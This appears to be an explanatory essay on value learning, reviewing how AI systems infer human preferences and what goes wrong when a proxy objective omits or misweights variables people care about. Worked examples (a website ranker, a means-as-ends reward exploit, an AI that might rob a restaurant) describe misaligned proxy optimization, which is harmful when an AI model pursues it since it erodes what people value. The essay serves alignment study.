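# Discovering the variables that humans care about: how an AI might find candidate values when no list is given

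## What it means to have no list of values

Value learning methods let an AI system infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, corrections or words, instead of having it programmed in by hand. *Value Learning*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, traces the idea to a 2011 proposal by Daniel Dewey. Dewey wanted to "provide an agent with a pool of possible utility functions" (rules that score outcomes), assign a probability to each, and update the probabilities with evidence. Somebody has to fill that pool first. Deciding what belongs in it without a list of what people care about is a different task from judging the functions already in it, and seems harder.

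### The standard setup

Call anything about the world a variable if it can differ from one situation to another and a person might care about it: how long a journey takes, how hot the soup is, whether a friend is in the room. (Robotics papers usually say "feature", and some others say "attribute".) A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or course of action a score, meant to express what the person wants. Its usual form is a weighted sum:

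R = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wk·vk

The v's are variables, and the w's are weights that set how much each variable counts and in which direction. A designer supplies the v's, and the algorithm learns the w's.

Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an early version of this problem in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted a machine to learn driving by watching a good driver, and they assumed that the driver's reward was a weighted sum of "known features". They list things drivers trade off, including following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and not changing lanes too often, and end the list with "and so on". In a footnote, they add that what a driver really maximizes may be personal happiness. An algorithm that needs a number for every state of the road can't use that description.

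Robot arms are also usually given a list of features. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a factory robot that attaches chair legs. Under the usual method, its designer gives it the distance to the chair, the angle of the leg and the orientation of the chair, and it has to learn that the angle matters more than the orientation. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, still "assume access to a candidate feature set", which may come from an engineer, a trained model or a language model. In their user study, they also told the twelve participants which four things the task was about before asking any questions, so both the robot and its teachers worked from a list that the researchers had written.

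The list of variables limits what a learner can infer about a person's preferences. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all preference descriptions it can consider, which in the standard setup includes only the possible weightings of the listed variables. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who pushes a robot's arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table. If distance to the table is missing from the list, the robot can only interpret the push as evidence about something else. Keeping a probability for every hypothesis in the space doesn't solve this, because the learner only compares those hypotheses with one another and never checks whether any of them is right. More data doesn't help either, because it can't move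 probability onto a hypothesis outside the space.

### The grandmother's house

In an invented example, a family's driving assistant has only travel time and cost on its list of variables. The direct route to the swimming pool takes 20 minutes, and another route, past the grandmother's house, takes 50. Both cost the same, but the family takes the longer route nine times in ten, which neither variable can explain.

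To get from choices to weights, the assistant needs a model of how people choose. The common one is the logistic model, also called Bradley–Terry, which Merker and colleagues use in a modified form. The probability of choosing A over B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

In this model, a person is equally likely to choose either of two equally good options. If one is better, the person sometimes chooses the worse one by mistake, but the probability of this approaches zero as the gap in reward grows.

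Because costs are equal, only time can explain the family's choices. Choosing the longer option nine times in ten means odds of 9 to 1, so 30·w = ln 9 = 2.197, and w = 0.073 for each extra minute. The weight is positive, which on this account means that the family enjoys sitting in the car.

If the family is now offered a pointless 90-minute detour around the ring road, the assistant predicts with over 99% confidence that they would prefer it to the direct route. The detour takes 70 minutes longer, and 70 × 0.073 gives odds of about 168 to 1. The assistant also predicts, with about 95% confidence, that they would prefer the detour to driving past the grandmother's.

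More data of the same kind makes the assistant surer of something false. After ten choices in the nine-to-one pattern, the usual 95% confidence interval for w runs from about 0.004 to 0.142, and at the low end the detour wins only 58% of the time. After a thousand choices, the interval runs from 0.066 to 0.080, and even at the low end the detour wins more than 99% of the time.

A different kind of data helps somewhat, but the assistant's model still leaves out the grandmother. Suppose the family also runs just as many ordinary errands, with the same two travel times and no grandmother on either route, and takes the 20-minute road nine times in ten. The two sets of choices now cancel out, so the best-fitting weight on travel time is zero. The assistant gives the two roads even odds on every trip, as if the family did not mind about time and picked roads at random. Bobu and colleagues concede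 the same weakness in their own method: a learner can mistake a missing variable for slight noise in the human's behavior.

Adding one variable to the list, equal to 1 if the route passes the grandmother's house and 0 otherwise, solves the problem with the choices unchanged. Weights of −0.073 per minute and +4.39 for the house reproduce both patterns exactly, and the probability of the pointless detour falls to 0.6%.

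Abbeel and Ng allowed for gaps in the list. If the true reward differs from the best weighted sum of the listed variables, their learner falls short of the expert by at most an amount proportional to the largest difference. (Later theorems on omitted variables are less reassuring.) This bound is good enough when the list omits something minor, but here the difference could be large because the list omits the reason for taking the long road.

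A similar mistake appears in experiments. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) simulated people walking through grid mazes with a pink goal and a yellow one. Some blocks had notches that people could walk through, but some walkers treated every block as solid. One of these walkers preferred the pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. A learner that modeled only rewards inferred, "confidently and incorrectly", that she valued yellow more. A learner that also modeled what she had noticed correctly inferred that she preferred pink, and the judgments of 100 human participants were closer to this second learner's. The parallel is loose, because the first learner omits the walker's view of the maze, not one of her values, but in both cases the learner explains a choice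 by the only thing it can vary.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes how Google learned a reward function from 110 million real trips and measured how often the recommended route exactly matched the driver's. The fastest route matched 39% of the time. Hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 43%, and the learned reward raised it to 50%. Travel time is evidently a poor summary of what drivers want, although some of the remaining mismatch must be noise that no list of values would remove.

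Much of the learned reward's flexibility came from giving each road segment on the map its own adjustable number. In Nottingham, the map data marked a good route as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the route anyway, so training put a large bonus on that one segment. This fixes the recommendation without identifying the variable that explains the drivers' choice. Because the bonus is tied to the segment, it does not carry over to other roads with open gates, and it would stay in place even if people's reason for driving there moved elsewhere.

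Mehta and Losey replace the hand-written list with a neural network trained to score the robot's raw state. This lets the robot learn tasks that no engineer foresaw. But the state description, in their case the positions of joints and objects, still limits what the network can learn. The network also outputs a score, so a person cannot easily tell what the robot has inferred they care about.

### Proposing, testing and stopping

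When no list is given, the work splits into three tasks. One is to propose candidates, meaning variables that people may care about but that nobody has tested yet. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) says that a robot should ideally detect when a person is responding to something outside its hypothesis space, identify what that is, and add it. The paper's method does only part of the detection, by making the robot learn less from a correction it cannot explain. A robot that knows something is missing still needs a source of ideas to work out that it is the grandmother's house, and the main proposals differ mostly in which source they use.

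The assistant next has to test its candidates, because many of them fit the same facts. The long road may also pass a bakery, avoid the motorway and have more trees. If the family only ever chooses between two routes, the assistant can't tell whether one of these or the grandmother explains the choice. It needs to ask, or to observe a trip for which the explanations predict different routes. Even with many varied trips, behavior alone doesn't fully determine what the family values. The assistant also needs separate evidence of endorsement, which is a person's agreement on reflection that a variable should count. Perhaps the long road passes a burger restaurant and the children make a fuss until the parents give in. The restaurant would then predict the family's choices very well, but the parents might be appalled to learn that their assistant was planning journeys around it.

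The AI also has to decide when to stop searching. A list that fits past choices well may still be incomplete, because those choices can't reveal the importance of a variable that has never varied. For example, if two routes both pass a person's grandmother's house, the choice between them can't show whether passing it matters to that person. But searching indefinitely uses up people's time and patience, and with enough candidates, some will fit the record by chance.

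### Why nobody can write the list down once

Designers should probably write a longer list of values, and a language model can draft one in seconds. But there are reasons to doubt that the list would stay adequate.

People differ in what they value. The Google researchers trained separate reward models for separate regions, and each model was less accurate on the other regions' roads. Drivers within a single town differ too, and most of them have no interest in this particular grandmother.

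Circumstances also change. Mehta and Losey expect robots to meet tasks and variables that no one programmed. For example, a robot arm newly brought onto a factory floor may have no variables for chair orientation or leg attachments. LessWrong's page raises the possibility that human values are somewhat mutable and that an advanced AI could itself affect them, in which case the system using a list could make it out of date.

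People also leave out what seems obvious. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) models a person who chooses a reward function by imagining what the robot would do with it, based on their own beliefs about the task and the robot's abilities. Someone who assumes the robot will keep off the flower beds has no reason to mention them. The reward function they choose is correct in the world as they picture it, but can still fail in the real one. The paper shows that in some cases no single reward function meets the person's expectations in both. People also have limited attention, so being less consistent about something doesn't mean they care about it less. Merker and colleagues describe someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen, who is careful around the hot stove and the overhead rack but less consistent about keeping the blade away from people.

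Bobu and colleagues also considered a longer list. They object that even a complex model isn't guaranteed to cover everything, and that a system that keeps rebuilding its hypothesis space from new data may overfit to the most recent data.

### What alignment papers mean by "values"

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) searched research on aligning AI with human values for a list of values, or at least an account of what could go on one. They took four heavily cited papers, most of them about training AI systems with human feedback, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two of five co-authors then coded each paper on thirteen questions, each with two possible answers and a "not applicable" option.

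They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, while 90% treat values as measurable. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, typically as records of which of two responses a rater marked as better. Another finding is that 91% do not specify which group of people's values they refer to.

The high share for preferences is partly due to the sampling, since papers that cite work on human feedback will tend to use human feedback. The coding is also less reliable than the review's text suggests. The text gives an average agreement between coders of around 85%, but the question-by-question figures in the review's table average about 70%. Coders agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treats values as measurable and 75% on whether it defines them. They agreed only 51% of the time on whether it treats values as fixed or changing, so the finding that 53% of papers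 treat them as fixed deserves little weight. The gap between the share of papers that treat values as measurable and the share that define them is too wide for errors of this size to explain.

Many of the 94 papers train neural networks on raw comparisons rather than working from a short fixed list of values. Most do not discuss what such a list would contain, and some leave the question out on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues, who assume in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that one can align a superhuman AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are.

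## What goes wrong when a variable is left out

A driving assistant that knows only about time and cost misreads the family, but they can ignore it as long as it only suggests routes. An AI that acts on an incomplete list can do more damage, because it can use up things the list omits to get more of the things on it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyzes when this leaves people worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

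They answer with two theorems about proxies, which are objectives that an AI optimizes in place of what people care about. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the loss from an incomplete list gives little protection here, because it can grow without limit as the AI lowers an omitted variable.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s1, ..., sL), one for each variable that a person values. The person's utility, U(s), is the true score, which the AI never observes. Utility rises whenever any variable rises and the others stay the same, so something people want less of, such as travel time, must be included with its sign reversed.

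The AI gets a proxy that depends on only J of the L variables and rises with each of those J. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost function C rises with every variable. Each variable i has a lower bound b_i. The AI changes the world bit by bit, staying within the feasible states, and brings the proxy as close as it can to its highest possible value.

Theorem 1 concerns where this process ends. If the state settles at some point s*, then

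s*_k = b_k for every variable k that the proxy omits.

To see why, suppose the state settled while an omitted variable was still above its lower bound. The AI could lower that variable slightly, freeing some resources without affecting the proxy. It could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a variable the proxy includes, so the state would not have settled. For example, an assistant that plans a family's week to save time and money will end up planning no visits to the grandmother, because visits use both.

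This argument holds only if every variable draws on the same limited resources. A referee for the machine learning conference NeurIPS remarked in the published 2020 reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work". That seems fair, because if an AI can shorten the family's commute without affecting anything the grandmother needs, leaving her off the list does her no harm.

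### A website with four values

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that ranks content for a website's users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is their sum, U = A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, which the model represents as a budget:

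A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because of the squares, each additional unit of a variable takes more resources than the last. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle for optimizing A + B.

The paper describes the site's starting point only as a chronological or random ranking with high diversity and well-being. The example here uses illustrative numbers that are not in the paper. The site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), which uses the whole budget and has a utility of 16, and no variable can fall below zero. The table shows where different proxies lead.

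| Proxy | Final state (A, B, C, D) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| A + B | (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| A + B + C | (5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0) | 17.3 |
| A + B + C + D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Optimizing A + B makes the designer worse off than leaving the site alone. Optimizing three of the four variables improves on the starting state, even though community well-being falls to zero.

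The loss from maximizing A + B comes late. Suppose the system raises A and B together and lowers C and D together. Utility first climbs from 16 to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls back to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1). From there the system can add only another 0.14 to A + B, and only by giving up the last unit of diversity and the last unit of well-being. Someone who watched only the proxy would see progress throughout. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, utility also rises at first and then falls off quickly.

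The result also depends on the starting point. From (3, 3, 3, 3), which has a utility of 12 and leaves 64 of the 100 units of budget unused, optimizing A + B raises utility to 14.1.

### How bad the loss can get

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss from leaving out a variable can be arbitrarily large. The condition is that, for every number u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the resulting state either violates the constraint C(s) ≤ 0 or has utility below u.

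Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to the following statement. For any utility level u, however low, any proxy that omits at least one variable, and any omitted variable k, there is a number B such that if the lower bound b_k is below B, optimizing the proxy ends with utility at u or lower.

The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. One of the states with utility of at least u has the highest proxy value, because the set of these states is compact. From that state, the AI can lower the omitted variable, provided it is still above its lower bound, and use the freed resources to raise a variable in the proxy. The proxy is then higher than in any state with utility of at least u, so an AI that keeps raising the proxy must eventually bring utility below u.

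The condition fails if trading one variable for another is always worthwhile. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of the two theorems, gives an example in which utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. Each extra unit of y requires giving up one unit of x but is worth twice as much, so the trade always raises utility. Theorem 2 therefore mainly covers cases where each further unit of a variable adds less utility or uses more of the budget, as on the website.

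Another of Neth's examples shows how much the lower bounds matter. A person values happiness (x) and beauty (y), utility is x + y, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The AI optimizes only happiness, which can't exceed 4.32 however much beauty it sacrifices. If beauty can't fall below 0, happiness and utility both end at 4.25. If beauty can fall to −10, happiness ends less than 0.1 higher, but utility drops to about −5.7.

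Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count the website as a case of Theorem 2, but its budget doesn't quite fit the theorem. A negative number has a positive square, so negative diversity would use up budget instead of freeing it. Optimizing A + B would bring the sum to 14.1 however low the bounds were.

One of Neth's two objections to relying on Theorem 2 is that the lower bounds may not be low. With both bounds at zero, optimizing happiness alone raises utility from 4 to 4.25 if x and y both start at 2, but lowers it from 6 to 4.25 if they both start at 3. The theorem's condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't show whether utility will rise or fall.

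The other objection is that the condition rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped curve, so utility always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every pair of states as before, and optimizing happiness alone still ends in the same bad state, but the condition no longer holds. It seems odd for a theory of harmful proxies to exclude this case, where the harm is the same.

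Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state where utility is highest, at least one omitted variable is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, the proxy then never leads to the best state. For example, the three-variable proxy on the website ends at a utility of 17.3, while the best state has a utility of 20.

Actual Balance holds when some omitted variable starts above its lower bound and every feasible state with that variable at its bound is worse than the start. Optimizing the proxy then eventually does more harm than doing nothing. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. On the website, A + B fails it because the designer could give up well-being alone and still reach 17.3, but harm still occurs because diversity and well-being are lost together.

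All of these results are about the long run. Neth notes that working out how soon the harm begins would require further assumptions about how the AI moves from one state to the next.

### A complete list with the wrong trade-offs

Neth calls a proxy that omits variables a "subset proxy" and describes two other ways a proxy can go wrong. It may include all the right variables but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up without weights because nobody knows the weights. Or it may measure something else that people believe is correlated with what they value. Theorem 1 can cover the correlated kind, since its proof doesn't use the true utility function, but it doesn't apply to a proxy that includes all the right variables.

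Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that omit nothing. They suppose researchers can guarantee that an AI's objective rises with every variable people value, which is more than anyone can guarantee today. The objective may still differ from people's utility in how much of one variable it gives up for another, so Cross and colleagues call it a tradeoff proxy.

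Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, which is the set of states where no variable can rise without another falling. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if optimizing it hard enough takes people's expected utility to η or lower, whatever the starting probabilities and whatever method the optimizer uses. Theorem 6.1 applies when the set of feasible combinations of variables is bounded:

An η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if U(s*) ≤ η for some state s* on the frontier.

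One half of the proof is simple. A proxy that rises with every variable can't be highest at a state off the frontier, because the AI could still raise one variable from there without lowering any other. So if people value every frontier state above η, no tradeoff proxy takes them down to η. For the other half, Cross and colleagues show how to take any frontier state and build a function that rises with every variable and has its single highest feasible point at that state. If people value that state at η or less, an AI optimizing this function ends there.

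Cross and colleagues give the example of a person whose utility is 2a + b and an AI that optimizes a + 2b. Suppose that a and b can't be negative and must add up to at most 10. The person would choose ten units of a, for a utility of 20. The AI chooses ten units of b, which gives the person a utility of 10, the lowest of any choice where a and b add up to 10.

The AI would make a similar mistake on the website if it optimized 10A + 10B + C + D, which includes all four variables but gives revenue and engagement ten times too much weight. It would end near (7.0, 7.0, 0.7, 0.7), with a utility of 15.5. That is below the starting utility of 16, and well below the 17.3 it would reach by leaving out well-being and weighting the other three variables correctly. The lowest point on the frontier is a corner such as (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. By Theorem 6.1, some proxy that rises with all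 four variables ends there, as does a proxy of revenue alone, so completing the list does not by itself improve the worst case in this example.

Cross and colleagues also describe an AI that buys ingredients and cooks for a restaurant. It cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are, and it has reliable data on both. On a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Every efficient mix of meals and satisfaction is the best outcome under some tradeoff proxy, including the one that maximizes meals and gives up satisfaction entirely. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same work, acknowledges in a footnote that people value far more than these two variables, so an AI that cared only about them might pay someone to rob a richer restaurant.

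So an AI needs to find the variables and learn how they trade off, including in states far from anything in its data. The website's designer might learn from experience what a little extra revenue is worth when A is near 1, but that may be a poor guide to what it is worth when A is near 7 and community well-being has almost disappeared.

A complete list can still go wrong by including something that people want only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a constructed example in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but then commits the AI to a very long stay in an ordinary state. A faulty reward function also gives the AI some credit for being in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. By staying there, the AI can average M/20, which is more than it would average by going on, so it never reaches the goal.

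### How likely these proxies are

Theorem 6.1 shows that bad tradeoff proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues say it doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. Estimating that requires a probability for each objective that training might produce. They considered assuming that simpler objectives are more likely, since there is evidence that machine learning favors them. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe the objectives, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

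Another of their theorems shows why proving that a bad objective exists is weak evidence that training would produce one. However strictly we test whether an AI's objective almost always agrees closely with people's utility, some objective passes the test and still leads to the worst possible state. The proof takes people's own utility function and adds a spike at the worst state, so narrow that the test is unlikely to find it. Cross and colleagues admit that this function is "not particularly natural", and training might never produce anything like it.

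In a forum post, *But exactly how complex and fragile*, Katja Grace guesses more optimistically that values an AI learns from data, even if they are somewhat off, would do much less damage than a list someone writes by hand. She compares the standard examples, in which a designer forgets to say that consciousness is good, to forgetting that faces have nostrils. A machine learning system's imperfect model of a face would usually still look very much like a face. This is plausible for typical cases, but an AI that searches for the highest-scoring state may find the few atypical ones where its model is wrong.

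### Revising the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is for the person to review, at fixed intervals, what the AI has done so far and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off.

If the AI may behave in the worst way the proxy allows, it could destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the safest choice would be to switch it off immediately. The analysis therefore assumes an "efficient" AI, which lowers an omitted variable only when this is needed to increase the variables in the proxy.

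The person then chooses which variables to include by their sensitivity. The sensitivity of variable i is

(∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i)

or how much utility the person gains for each extra unit of resources spent on that variable. On the website, this is 1/(2·s_i). At the start, it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and only 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

If the proxy contains the J variables with the highest sensitivities, then near the current state any efficient step that raises the proxy also raises utility (Theorem 3). The theorem assumes that U and C are smooth and that each extra unit of a variable adds no more to U, and no less to C, than the unit before it. Each stage is an improvement if the person revises the proxy before the AI has moved too far, so the AI has to work slowly enough for the person to keep up. The guarantee no longer holds when the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal.

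On the website, A + B is the right proxy to start with. If the system takes equally from diversity and well-being, it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), where all four sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop it. If it takes only from diversity, it reaches about (4.1, 4.1, 4.1, 7). Revenue, engagement and diversity then have equal sensitivities, so the guarantee for a two-variable proxy ends there. Utility at that point is 19.4, much better than 16 but short of the best possible 20.

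Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the process can reach the best state if the AI holds every omitted variable constant and the proxy always includes the most and the least sensitive variables. Holding a variable constant is hard when nobody has identified it, and it may be undesirable. Another NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height isn't in the proxy. The AI would have to keep cutting the tree to hold its height constant.

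The same referee's more basic objection was that calculating sensitivities requires the true utility function, and if the person could supply that, the AI could optimize it directly. The referee added that people often don't know which variables matter most to them. Neth points out that the most sensitive variables change along the way, so the person must be able to measure all of them, but the proxy was used because measuring them was difficult. The remedy suits someone who knows what they value but can't put it all into one objective. It doesn't identify variables the person has never thought of.

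Neth suggests a version that assumes less, in which the person runs the best proxy available, stops when life seems to be getting worse, and then tries to build a better one. They only need to notice the direction of change, although this can be hard if the harm is delayed or has some other cause. The website's designer could also notice that things were getting worse without knowing that the missing variable was community well-being.

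## Asking people what they care about

The simplest way to find a missing variable is to ask people. The website's designer could have asked users what made the site worth visiting, and the family could have told the driving assistant about the grandmother. Asking works only to the extent that people can say what matters to them, which decision researchers have measured.

### How much people leave off their own lists

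*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments with business students. "Objective" is the usual word in decision research for a variable that someone wants more or less of. In the first experiment, students imagined choosing an MBA program and wrote down everything relevant to the choice. They then read a master list of 28 items, such as location, the availability of electives and room for personal growth. The researchers had compiled this list by brainstorming and talking to earlier students. The students ticked every item that was relevant to them and marked the ones that matched something they had written. The remaining ticked items were variables that they recognized as their own but had not listed.

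The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked 13.6 items on average and had left 7.6 of them, or 56%, off their own lists. When students ranked their ten most important items, about four of the ten were ones they had left off, and 71% had omitted at least one of their top five.

Students who have just seen how much they forgot may not rank the items neutrally, so the second experiment added a delay. Seventy executive MBA students completed the lists, and the 63 who answered a follow-up e-mail ranked their top items about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. Thirty-five percent had not listed the item they now ranked first, compared with 10% in the first experiment.

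The third experiment involved 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think about their lists, with a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still left off 53% of the items they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the missed items 6.8 on average, and of the items they had listed 7.4.

Ticking a box is easy, so the students may have ticked whatever sounded sensible. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and had no reason to rate items highly if they had ticked them for show. The researchers also added an item that nobody had mentioned, "allows me to mentor other employees", to the final rating task, where it scored only 2.9. So students didn't rate everything highly, but this doesn't show whether they ticked items too readily, because the item was never on the master list. The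 experiments also don't separate ends from means. For example, a student may want good networking contacts only because they lead to a job.

Other features of the design make people's lists look more complete than they were. Students matched items generously. One, for example, counted having multicultural coworkers as meeting senior managers. Students also couldn't tick a variable that was missing from both their own list and the master list. "About half" seems a reasonable estimate of what people omit in decisions like these, but it doesn't mean that they omit half of their ultimate values.

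Longer interviews don't seem to solve the problem. Keeney spent about an hour with each of 12 executives at Seagate Software, asking about customers, shareholders, society and their personal hopes, and then sent each of them a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. This comparison is less strict than those in the experiments, because the executives approved the combined list as a group instead of each ticking the items they shared. Still, it suggests that an easy way to find candidates is to pool what several people say and then ask each person which items are theirs.

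Bond and colleagues conclude that a choice model built only on the variables people report will often have omitted variable bias, which is the driving assistant's mistake.

### Which prompts help

Two years later, the same researchers tried to improve the lists. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), they first asked students why they had missed so many of their reasons for choosing a poster. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% described thinking too narrowly and 36% described thinking too little.

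The researchers looked for the same narrowness in their earlier data by sorting each master list into four categories. In the first experiment, students had listed 2.6 items from the category they covered best and 0.6 from the one they covered worst. An even spread would have given 1.8 and 1.4, respectively. Part of this gap is an artifact of ordering each student's categories by the number of items listed, since the top category would then exceed the average even if students recalled items at random.

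In the most informative experiment, 295 students listed an average of 6.4 reasons for choosing an internship, and each then received one of six prompts to add more. Five of the prompts began with a statement that people usually list less than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt, and that most can find more with a little effort.

| Prompt | Items added, on average | Students who added any |
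|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| People usually miss more than half; add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
| The same message; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same message; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same message; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same message, with four categories to think about | 3.56 | 81% |

Students rated the added items about as highly as their original ones (7.23 against 7.28), so they weren't padding their lists to reach the target. People add very little when asked "anything else?" and much more when told that they have probably missed half of their items. Once they know this, suggesting categories adds no reliable benefit.

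Showing people examples can make them leave out more of what they care about. In another experiment, with 158 MBA students, some saw four sample items before they started writing. They left out an average of 10.8 of the items they later ticked, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no examples. Memory researchers have similarly found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

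Bond and colleagues therefore recommend that people first write a list alone, then try to roughly double it, perhaps with the help of categories, and look at a ready-made list only at the end. An AI interviewer could easily follow this order. It would still need to suggest candidates that the person hadn't thought of, because even after the better prompts, seeing a list of about 30 items reminded students of many more that mattered to them.

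### Interviews run by a language model

A language model can conduct thousands of interviews at once and adapt each question to the previous answer. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used GPT-4 to interview 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They call their method moral graph elicitation.

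The process starts with a chat between a participant and GPT-4. The participant picks one of three messages that ChatGPT might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do his homework, or one from someone who wants to know what weapons the January 6 rioters used. GPT-4 asks what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. If the participant answers with a rule or a slogan, as people often do, GPT-4 can ask what good thing the rule protects, when the participant has lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. Each question is meant to find out what that person pays attention to when choosing.

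Klingefjord and colleagues focus on attention because they follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Suppose you are picking a restaurant where you can reconnect with an old friend. You check that it is open, but only as a means to the meal. You also look for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation, and this counts as a value because intimacy is part of what you cherish in the friendship. GPT-4 has instructions to check for this difference, which should keep it from mistaking some means for ends.

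GPT-4 then writes a "values card", with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to attend to. The card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, lists moments when someone's eyes light up with interest, signs of genuine curiosity, and opportunities to guide people towards their passions. The detail helps separate values that share a name. Two people may both say they value honesty, but one attends to the strength of the evidence for a claim and the other to whether the words feel true to who they are. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

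Many cards describe nearly the same value in different words, so the system compares each new card with the existing ones before the participant sees it. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents what they care about. The final set had 85 distinct values.

Participants next judge whether one value is wiser than another. A value is wiser in a given context if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other value there, because the wiser one makes clearer what was important about the other or balances it with other concerns. This is hard to judge in the abstract, so GPT-4 writes stories about people whose values change. In one, a person who wanted to instill discipline realizes that the point was a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can be a better way to foster it. Each participant reads three such stories and answers "yes,"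 "no" or "not sure" to whether the person became wiser.

If a majority agree, the system draws an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one and labels it with the context. The result is the moral graph, which had 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues find the leading values in each context using PageRank, an algorithm devised for ranking web pages. With this method, if people judge B wiser than A and C wiser than B, C also gains from the votes for B.

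They wanted this to bring out the values of people with relevant experience. In 60 of the chats, participants mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, in 22% of the chats, was "Informed Autonomy". As the votes came in, that value rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. This result is encouraging but covers only one value in one scenario.

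Among participants, 89% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. An appendix describes the second figure as the share of people who put the winning value ahead of their own, which is a much stronger claim than the survey question supports.

The method works well for finding variables. Three questions produced 85 candidates, with contexts attached, and no designer had to write the list. But each chat produces only one card, so the method relies on pooling many people's answers and reveals little about the full range of what any one person cares about. The graph also orders values by wisdom without weighting them, so it doesn't show how much of one value to give up for another. An AI needs to know this even when its list is complete.

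### Asking about examples

People think of some variables only when they see a relevant case. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a dialogue system around such cases. In their first study, 21 people watched four agents gather apples and garbage on a small grid where each agent owned one orchard. The participants had to teach the system to recognize when the blue agent was behaving "respectfully".

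The system groups recorded episodes by similarity and shows one from each group. The participant says whether the agent was respectful and why. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guesses which features of the behavior the participant is using and suggests others they could consider. The participant explains why these do or don't matter, and can revise their earlier answers. Finally, the system uses a separate prompt containing the whole conversation to instruct a language model to judge new episodes as the participant would.

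From the conversations, the researchers identified 12 features that participants used, including whether the agent stayed in its own orchard and whether it collected garbage before apples. One participant used a single feature and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set. So even when everyone agrees on a word such as "respect", an AI has to find out which variables each person means by it.

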